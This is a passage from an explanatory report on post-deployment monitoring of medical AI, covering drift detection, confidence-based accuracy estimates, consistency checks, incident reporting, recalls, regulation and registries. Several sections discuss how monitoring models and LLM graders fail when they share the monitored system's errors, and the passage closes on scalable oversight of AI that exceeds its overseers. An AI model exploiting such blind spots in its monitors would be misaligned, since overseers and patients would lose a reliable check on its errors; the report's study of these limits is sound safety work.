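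*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends treating monitoring as a formal test like this one, with a threshold for how much deterioration is acceptable. Hospitals would then at least have to work out whether they have enough patients to detect that much deterioration. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that methods that need true answers are better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of trouble that are available before the true answers are.

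### Watching for changes in the data

Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters how well a deployed system performs. Nobody can measure performance without true answers, but a computer can check whether the images or the outputs have changed. To compare images, it takes one batch from when the system was working well and one recent batch, then uses a neural network to reduce each image to a list of numbers. A statistical test estimates how likely a difference this large would be if both batches came from the same population. At a busy hospital, the test could detect within days that a new scanner was making every image slightly brighter.

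In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested data drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. The model's area under the curve, averaged across its target diseases, barely changed.

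An average can hide problems with individual diseases, though. When Kore and colleagues varied how many patients came from each hospital, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some diseases changed more.

Their detector needed a lot of images. With batches of 500, it never detected an increase in the share of men, and with batches of 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. The detector's sensitivity also varied by age group, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%.

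An alarm from a monitoring system doesn't show that patients are at risk. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray models in ways that had no effect on the final layer, so every output stayed the same and no patient could have been affected. A detector monitoring those internal numbers still raised the alarm in all six tests, while one monitoring the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, the internal detector raised the alarm 97% of the time and the output detector 52%.

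Badea and colleagues then checked which signals predicted how much the models' errors would grow. The internal signals did no better than guessing the average increase, while a simple measure, the change in the average predicted probability, did best. Both models had failed the team's minimum standard for accuracy, so the exact figures may not apply to better software. But *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) also found that performance doesn't always get worse when the data change, and sometimes improves.

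Accuracy can also fall sharply while the data hardly change. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, REDMOD flagged 1,944 people, or 19.4%. Suppose an update cut its sensitivity from 73% to 40% without changing its false alarms. It would miss 60 of the 100 cancers instead of 27, but it would flag 1,911 people, or 19.1%. A hospital that tracked only the share of patients flagged would need almost 90,000 patients to detect this change as reliably as in the breast screening example. If the hospital knew who had cancer, it would need fewer than 20 people with cancer, or about 2,000 patients in total.

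This happens because nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the outputs mostly reflect healthy people. For rare diseases, drift detection is therefore most useful as a prompt to collect true answers. Kore and colleagues recommend using it this way when true answers are slow or expensive to collect, so that a hospital pays for a full evaluation only when something seems to have changed.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

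Many models give a probability with each output. If those probabilities are well calibrated, a hospital can estimate the number of errors by adding them up. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 30% probability of cancer. About 30 of the flags should be right. If it leaves 8,000 patients unflagged, with an average probability of 0.34%, the hospital can estimate without testing any of them that the model has probably missed about 27 cancers.

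*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) proves that such estimates are right on average if the model is perfectly calibrated for the patients it is now seeing. It also shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the number of errors. But a hospital can't check the calibration without true answers for those patients, so it has to assume that the calibration measured on earlier patients still holds.

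That assumption fails if the disease becomes rarer. In REDMOD's test set, where 63 of 493 people had cancer, about 36% of the people it flagged had cancer. A model calibrated on that set would give flagged patients an average probability of about 36%. In a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, the same model would flag 1,944 of 10,000 people, and its probabilities would add up to about 700 cancers among them, when only 73 of them would have cancer. A hospital could correct the probabilities if it knew how common the disease was among its patients, but for a cancer nobody can see, it would have to wait for follow-up to learn that.

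Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can solve this in general. Without an assumption about what has changed, the same images are compatible with different error rates. An invented example shows why. A model is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so it flags 170 people. A year later it flags 240 out of 1,000. Two explanations fit:

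| | More people have suspicious-looking scans, but a scan of either kind carries the same risk as before | The disease has become more common, but ill and healthy people's scans look the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 240 | 240 |
| People who are ill | 131 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% |
| Ill people missed | 18 | 40 |

Statisticians call the change in the middle column covariate shift and the one on the right label shift. The number of missed patients more than doubles from one column to the other, and nothing in the images or the outputs shows which column is correct. A third possibility is concept shift, in which the scans look the same as before but their connection with the disease has changed.

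*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) used chest X-rays to compare several ways of estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence. The estimates were off by about 0.7 percentage points on average for new patients from the dataset used for training, and by about 5 points for patients from other datasets. All the methods performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was.

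Flühmann and colleagues also trained a model on X-rays with added white bars, which they placed mostly on images of ill patients so that the model could use the bars as a shortcut. They then tested it on images where the bars were no longer associated with the disease. The confidence scores dropped, which revealed part of the problem, but the estimates were still too optimistic.

Adjusting a model's confidence at one hospital can make that confidence more misleading at another. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from one dataset and tested them on another hospital system's. The area under the curve fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The models had been slightly underconfident on the original patients, so the researchers used a standard correction that pushed their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. On the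 new patients, this raised the average confidence in wrong answers in all four tests. In the test for fluid around the lungs, one model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 72% to 76%.

One of the models focused on the upper right of the chest in 15 of the 18 cases where it confidently and correctly identified a collapsed lung, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such errors arose because it had learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the original dataset. They fitted the correction on only 202 X-rays. A larger set might have given a better correction, but the X-rays would still have come from the wrong hospital.

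These methods work better when the cause of the change is known. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for covariate shift in tables of records. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) focuses on changes in image acquisition, such as different scanner settings. Its tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in realistic classification tasks. A hospital that has just replaced its scanner could reasonably use such a tool, but couldn't rely on it to detect that cancer has become rarer among its patients.

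### Checking for contradictions

Some errors show up as contradictions between a model's own outputs. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) check model outputs against rules that the true answers must obey, even if nobody knows those answers. For instance, a team can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to get past the group stage. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

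Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, for contradictions in its scores. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing.

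A hospital could run similar checks. A patient's predicted risk of cancer within three years should never be lower than the predicted risk within two. Shifting a scan by a few pixels shouldn't change a flag to an all-clear. These checks cost little to run, need no follow-up, and don't depend on a clinician seeing what the software detected.

Consistency checks can find errors even when a treatment decision prevents anyone from learning the true outcome. Fluri and colleagues asked a language model to make bail decisions, where nobody can learn whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended. The model was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. Similarly, if a coma model gave the same patient a 5% chance of recovery from one recording and a 40% chance from another made minutes later, doctors would know that at least one figure was wrong,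 even if they had already decided to withdraw life support.

But passing a consistency check doesn't show that a model is right. BMJ Group calls the changes that REDMOD detected "a reliable indicator of subsequent clinical disease" because the software gave the same answer on 90% to 92% of repeat scans. Yet software that flagged every patient would also give the same answer on 100% of repeat scans.

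The repeat scans give a minimum error rate. If a patient's true condition didn't change between two scans, one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so conflicts in 8% to 10% of pairs mean at least 4% to 5% of the answers were wrong. REDMOD's actual error rates are much higher. It misses 27% of cancers and flags 19% of healthy people. Even the minimum isn't certain, because the scans were months apart and a cancer could have started in between.

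### Comparing different models

A hospital can also run a second model on the same scans and count how often the two disagree. But the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of patients, and half of each model's errors are shared. Both are then wrong on 5% of patients, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they disagree on 10%. An analyst who assumes that the models make independent errors at the same rate *e* will expect them to disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of patients. Setting this equal to 10% gives an estimated error rate of about 5.3%, just over half the true rate.

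| Share of each model's errors that are shared | How often the models disagree | Error rate the analyst infers | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Models appear safer the more errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that internally consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to find, so estimates based on agreement fail.

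Medical models share errors. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs in Lung Cancer Screening* (2026), four models that read both images and text all missed the same lung nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. All four named the wrong part of the lung in 23.3% of cases, more than twice the expected 10.9%. Because all four models were wrong in these cases, a vote among them could not have corrected the errors.

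*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult real cases and found a similar pattern. All seven missed the same hidden second fracture on a hip X-ray, and six chose the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. None expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer on any case it got wrong. *ClinEdge* concludes that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion" when independently built systems make the same mistakes. The cases were chosen to be hard, so the results are weak evidence of how often systems share mistakes on ordinary patients.

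More capable models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models improve, even after accounting for the agreement that comes from higher accuracy alone. Using a different type of model may not help much. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) cites research in which making models more diverse reduced the benefit of combining them.

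Clinicians and AI also make some of the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that mammogram lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and software are wrong about the same patients. This audit would show how much protection a second reader adds, but it needs a reference standard, so it can't replace the true answers.

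### Five models checking a sixth

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford describe a monitor of this kind that they built for an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five neural networks to do the same task as the product. The maker doesn't reveal how the product works, so the monitor uses only its final answer. The monitor counts how many of the five networks agree with that answer and shows the radiologist a recommendation to trust it more, the same or less.

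The team tested it on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed bleeding:

| | Product was right | Product was wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was four times as likely to be wrong when a network disagreed with it, so disagreement was a useful warning. But in 138 cases, almost a quarter of all the product's errors, every network in the monitor agreed with the wrong answer. The published counts imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds, or about 9% of all patients with bleeding. Most of the 138 cases involved very small bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement in such cases could give clinicians "false confidence".

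The monitor also creates extra work, because a radiologist would look again at any scan that the product cleared but all five networks flagged for bleeding. If 30% of patients had bleeding, these reviews would raise accuracy by 3.4%, and 1.1% of cases would be reviewed unnecessarily. If only 5% had bleeding, accuracy would rise by 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases would be reviewed unnecessarily. A hospital might still accept the extra reviews, since missing a bleed is much worse than rereading a scan.

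All these gains assume the reviewing radiologist is always right. That is a reasonable simplification for bleeding, which radiologists can usually see when they look carefully. It fails for a REDMOD flag, because looking again wouldn't show whether the flag is correct.

The five networks learned from 18,370 public scans, and Fang and colleagues didn't know whether the product's maker had used the same scans. If it had, some of the shared errors could come from the common training data. A hospital buying a monitor for a commercial product will often face the same uncertainty.

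### Extracting answers from later reports

Language models can extract diagnoses from thousands of radiology reports, which hospitals can then compare with the AI's outputs. This saves radiologists from labelling scans by hand. But a report contains only what the radiologist noticed and chose to write down, so it has the same limits as other expert labels.

Radiology reports can omit findings that are visible on the image. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels taken from images with labels taken from reports. In a set of 650 X-rays, people who looked at the images marked fluid around the lungs as present in 136 after resolving their disagreements, while people who read only the reports marked it in 92 or 93. Radiologists may leave out a finding because it is already known or doesn't answer the doctor's question, so software that detects a real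 finding can appear wrong when checked against the report.

The extracted answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the software being monitored. Kore and colleagues point out that clinical notes about obese patients tend to be more negative in tone, which might affect how a language model labels the notes. If a hospital began to treat more obese patients, the monitored software's measured accuracy could change even if its real accuracy didn't.

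Reports written months or years later are more useful. A scan or biopsy report that describes a pancreatic tumour two years after the flag is a delayed label. A language model could help match that report to the old output, but it can't shorten the delay.

### Monitoring general-purpose models

Hospitals increasingly use one language model for many tasks, such as writing discharge summaries, answering patients' questions and translating instructions. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary drift monitoring, which compares today's patients with those in the training data, doesn't fit such models. A general-purpose model wasn't trained for one task or one group of patients, and hospitals often don't know what was in its training data.

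They propose monitoring capabilities instead of tasks. A hospital would, for example, group all the tasks that rely on summarising and look for problems across the group. In their hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to write summaries of hospital stays, notes from recorded appointments and discharge instructions. All three occasionally leave out information, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern in one task alone. Pooling the reports shows that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and the hospital fixes all three tasks by shortening it.

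To see why pooling helps, suppose three tasks each normally have four reported omissions a month, and this month each has seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more in one task about 11% of the time, so nobody would pay much attention. Together, the tasks have 21 omissions instead of 12, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Pooling works only if the tasks share a cause, though. If just one had got worse, including the other two would make the increase harder to detect.

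This approach suits errors that someone can find by comparing the output with its source, such as an omission from a summary. It is less useful for a diagnosis that nobody can confirm yet. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight.

Hospitals can't check every output by hand, so the proposal relies partly on other language models to grade the outputs, with people reviewing the flagged cases. The graders need regular checks against human judgement. If a grader makes the same mistake as the first model, it will pass the wrong output and no person will review it. Reviewing a random sample of the passed outputs would reduce this risk, but only for mistakes the reviewers can recognise.

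### Combining a few true answers with many estimates

Because true answers are expensive, hospitals can collect them in a small random audit and use them to correct a cheaper estimate that covers all patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls for more research on how to make the best use of a few true answers, including by combining them with such estimates.

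Suppose an AI has read 10,000 scans, and a second model marks 6% of its outputs as probably wrong. The hospital then gives a definitive test to 400 of the patients, chosen at random, and finds that the AI was wrong about 40 of them (10%). The second model had marked only 24 of these 400 outputs (6%), so it underestimated the error rate by 4 percentage points. The hospital adds those 4 points to the 6% estimate for all 10,000 scans and gets 10%.

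The audit alone would also have given 10%, but less precisely. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 for the combined estimate. To match that precision with an audit alone, the hospital would have had to test about 700 patients instead of 400.

The benefit depends on the second model recognising many of the AI's errors. If it misses the same errors as the AI, the random audit still keeps the estimate right on average, but adding the model improves its precision little or not at all. The second model also can't make up for an audit that contains hardly any errors. In the pancreas example, 400 unflagged patients would include only one or two of the missed cancers, and a second model that couldn't detect those cancers either would add nothing.

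The table shows what each method can reveal about the different kinds of error.

| Method | Visible but missed | Invisible, but checkable later | Hidden by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting later outcomes | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly | No, and may count an error as a success |
| Watching for changes in the data | Only that conditions have changed | Only that conditions have changed | Only that conditions have changed |
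| Adding up the model's confidence | An estimated number, if calibration holds | An estimated number, if calibration holds | No, because nobody can check the calibration |
| Checking for contradictions | Only errors that cause a contradiction | Only errors that cause a contradiction | Only errors that cause a contradiction |
| Comparing models | Only errors the models don't share | Only errors the models don't share | Shows that the models can't all be right |
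| Extracting answers from reports | If a radiologist wrote down the finding | Once a later report describes the disease | No |
| Capability-based monitoring | Yes, if someone can check the output against its source | Rarely | No |
| A random audit combined with estimates | Yes | Yes, if a definitive test or follow-up exists and the audit is large enough | No |

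## Do incident reports and regulators' surveillance find these errors?

Regulators mostly learn that a medical device is failing when somebody reports a problem. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, which collects the reports in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they recurred (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Clinicians can also report problems voluntarily.

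An incident report requires someone to notice that something went wrong, suspect the device and file the report. Undetectable errors usually go unreported because no one notices them. Suppose REDMOD clears a patient whose pancreatic cancer appears 16 months later. The patient's doctors may not know that any software analysed the old scan. If they find out, they will also learn that REDMOD misses about a quarter of such cancers, so one more miss hardly suggests a fault. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a miss within the expected rate is arguably neither.

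In a hypothetical example, REDMOD analyses the scans of 100,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have a hidden cancer, and misses 270 of the cancers. Someone looks up the old output for one in ten of the missed patients, suspects the software in one in ten of those cases, and reports half of their suspicions. The FDA would then receive one or two reports. If an update cut REDMOD's sensitivity from 73% to 40%, it would miss 600 cancers, and the FDA could expect three reports. But the FDA would receive three or more about 15% of the time even without the update. A low number of reports is therefore not evidence that such software is safe.

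### What the American reports describe

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Three products account for almost three-quarters of the reports:

| Product | What it does | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux's mass spectrometry system | Identifies microorganisms grown from patients' samples | 319 |
| Dario | Measures blood sugar with a meter and a phone app | 275 |
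| HeartFlow | Analyses blood flow to the heart | 101 |
| All others | | 248 |

Most of the bioMérieux reports describe misidentified microorganisms, and the main complaint about Dario is wrong blood sugar readings. A laboratory can repeat an identification with another method, and a person with diabetes can prick their finger again. So the reports may cluster where mistakes are easy to check, not where they are most dangerous. Babic and colleagues warn against treating these products as the worst, because nobody knows how often people use each device and some makers may be more diligent about reporting.

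The paper's table doesn't support its claim that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, because the four largest product categories contain only 82%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, and most of the 823 devices can have had few reports, if any.

One HeartFlow report comes closer to an undetectable error. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result, and later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan. The earlier result was questioned because the patient fell ill and returned for more tests. A report would have been much less likely if the patient had moved to another city or the disease had taken five years to appear.

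Even when a report exists, it may contain too little information for anyone to investigate the error. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Babic and colleagues say that 73% didn't state whether the reporter was a health professional, though the counts they publish give 65%. Each of these details was missing less often in reports on medical devices in general. A missing date is a particular problem for software, because investigators may be unable to tell which version produced the error.

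The database classifies 857 of the 943 reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death report attributed the death to the device. In an earlier study, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI itself. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell.

The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, suggests adding reporting fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital treats (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). These fields would help people describe a problem they had already found, but wouldn't help them find one.

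### What recalls find

Manufacturers can also recall a device, which often means correcting it rather than removing it from use. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The researchers searched MAUDE for reports on each device and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action.

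| Where the researchers found an entry | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and the European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with an entry in either source were about ten times as likely to have a recall as those without. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry, so people following both sources would have had no warning about them.

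The most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), how the software ran (11) and what output it gave (10). Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Software-only products may be safer because they have no hardware to fail. But they harm patients mainly by giving wrong answers, which are the failures people are most likely to overlook.

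Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing evidence raises the risk of recall, but the result is weak. The adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices with missing study information as for devices with a study, and the 95% credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference.

Wrong outputs sometimes lead to recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

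That speed suggests the errors were fairly easy to find. In Ren's study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Among the cancers REDMOD flagged, the median time from scan to diagnosis was 475 days. Even if hospitals had started using REDMOD on the day it was authorised, fewer than half of the first patients with flagged cancers would have been diagnosed by day 458.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that AI devices had lower rates of recalls and adverse event reports than other devices that reached the market by the same route. This could mean that AI devices cause less harm or that their errors are harder to notice, and we can't tell which from the reports.

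### What the FDA is considering

The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024 and has now authorised more than 1,600. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, under FDA rules the agency judges a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs (RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). It received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals and doctors' groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, while patients asked for more openness about how devices perform. The industry group AdvaMed opposed new requirements that would duplicate existing ones. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked"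 models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale, but drift affects locked models too.

In August 2026, the FDA followed up with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. In it, the agency says it is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks "through greater reliance on postmarket monitoring" (Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026)). Manufacturers might need less evidence before selling a product if they monitored it more closely afterwards.

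Whether this is a good trade depends on what the monitoring can find. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes three options:

- **Repeating the benchmark tests.** The maker would rerun the tests the device passed before approval. This could reveal that an update had made the software worse, even if clinicians couldn't see its new errors, provided the test's answers didn't come from clinicians' judgement alone. It wouldn't show that a hospital's patients had changed.
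- **Reviewing a sample of outputs.** Independent clinicians would check real inputs and outputs, but they could find only the errors that a clinician can recognise.
- **Monitoring for drift.** This could show that the data or outputs had changed, but usually not whether patients were at risk.

None of these options involves finding out what later happened to the patients. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. This would work only for errors that the supervising software doesn't also make.

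Innolitics, which helps companies get medical software approved, favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal every failure. Those drawbacks are real, but a study with a strong reference standard is one of the few ways to find errors that clinicians can't detect, and none of the three options can replace it. The trade makes more sense for a chatbot whose mistakes a doctor can find by reading the conversation.

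The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*). Provider groups again asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the agency to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when judging a device's risk (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). This is reasonable when the reviewer can recognise a wrong output. Otherwise, it would lower a device's official risk without making patients safer.

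New rules may be a long way off. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper rather than guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring proposals might require them. She adds that the FDA has accepted the same trade in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar discussion paper in 2019. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

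A more practical step is a contract between the FDA and ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI will help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November but gave no budget, timetable or list of hospitals. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports. Like MAUDE, the network will miss errors that clinicians can't detect, so the measurement project matters more for these errors, but it will need patients' later diagnoses to find them.

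Schabacker also doubts that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray offers much protection, unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. He advises hospitals to decide, before installing a device, who has the authority to take it offline.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather data on their products in use actively and systematically, and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents. This rule could reveal a problem that no single report would show, but manufacturers can count only the incidents that someone has recognised. The regulation doesn't specifically require them to link each AI output to the patient's later diagnosis.

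The EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for a period that suits each system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is long enough for a sepsis alert, but a hospital that deleted REDMOD's logs after six months would lose the record of most outputs before it could learn whether they were right.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI products and ways of regulating them under the agency's supervision. The first round included a service from Newton's Tree for monitoring AI products across hospitals. Such trials are a good way to learn what monitoring is feasible, but they involve only a handful of products and don't track the many others already in use.

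### How registries exposed failing hips

Orthopaedic joint registries can identify a failing product even when no one suspects a problem. They record the model, date and patient for every artificial hip that surgeons implant, as well as every revision (an operation to replace or repair the implant). They then compare how often each model needs revision.

Surgeons discovered the problem with the ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moved inside a metal socket, through registry data. Wear could release metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In 2007, the Australian registry reported that surgeons were revising the ASR more often than expected. Its maker, DePuy, withdrew it from Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, when British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed a revision within five years.

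A single surgeon could easily have missed the pattern. Suppose an ordinary hip implant needs revision within five years in 3% of patients and a bad one in 12%. A surgeon who implants 40 of the bad model can expect about five revisions instead of one, and some of those patients will have the revision at a different hospital. The surgeon might blame infection, the patients' weight or bad luck. In a registry with 4,000 of these implants, there would be 480 revisions instead of 120.

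Each surgeon knew that their patient needed another operation, but nobody had to decide whether the implant was to blame. The same approach could work for AI. When a cancer appears years after a clear scan, doctors only need to record the cancer, which national cancer registries already do. Van Winkel and her colleagues used this approach with their Dutch mammograms, but only once, for research, on old images.

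### What a registry for AI would need

A permanent version would have to hold the following for every patient, including those the software didn't flag:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Good results from an old version can hide a bad update |
| The input, such as the scan | Nobody can check whether the software received the right image |
| The output, including low scores | Researchers can't count misses |
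| What the clinician did | A cancer the AI missed looks the same as one it flagged and the clinician dismissed |
| The later diagnosis or outcome | Nobody knows which outputs were right |

A large registry would shorten part of the wait. England screens about two million women a year, so if every unit used the same software, a registry would need less than two weeks instead of almost two years to gather the 61,000 women needed to detect a 25% rise in interval cancers. It would still have to wait two years or more for those cancers to appear.

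Engineers can test a new version of AI software on old scans whose outcomes are already known, which surgeons can't do with a new hip implant. A registry that had kept those scans could therefore screen each update, before any hospital installed it, for errors that no clinician could detect. The old scans wouldn't reflect newer scanners or a changed population, so the registry would have to keep following new patients too. It would also have to withhold some scans from the software's makers, who could otherwise train the software on the same scans and outcomes used to test it.

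Registry comparisons can mislead because hospitals that use different products also treat different patients. A hip implant, for example, can look bad because surgeons choose it for very active people. A registry also wouldn't show what would have happened to a coma patient if doctors had not withdrawn life support, but it could at least record that decision so that researchers didn't count the death as a correct prediction.

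### Who would do the work and pay for it

Few hospitals could build this alone. In a 2023 survey that Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. Such a check may cover a single period and may compare the model's output with answers that are available quickly. The American Hospital Association says some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for ongoing monitoring, and that many of them have not adopted AI tools for this reason.

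The Association wants vendors to take responsibility for how their tools perform. Vendors are best placed to know which version was running and what had changed. But they don't normally learn which patients later developed cancer, and they have little commercial reason to look for errors nobody has noticed. The lawyer Kayla Cristales predicts in MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". The search for undetectable errors would then fall to companies that normally don't have the diagnoses needed to find them.

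Joint replacement registries are a possible model for dividing the work. Public or professional bodies run them, hospitals submit the records, and in Australia the government recovers the cost from the companies that sell the implants. A small charge on each AI product could pay for a similar registry. Makers would supply version records, and an independent body would link the software's outputs to diagnoses. Companies would probably pass the charge on to hospitals, as the American Hospital Association says they already often do with the FDA's application fees. Even so, one shared registry should cost less than having every hospital follow its own patients, and it would include patients whose cancer was diagnosed at a different hospital from the one that ran the software.

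## What does medicine suggest for overseeing AI that exceeds its overseers?

A radiologist who can't check a REDMOD flag faces an early version of a problem that AI safety researchers expect to become common. These researchers study scalable oversight, or how people could supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. Most of their experiments use reading comprehension, code or logic puzzles with known answers. Medicine has less theory about supervision, but patients' later health often shows whether a decision was right.

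### Sandwiching

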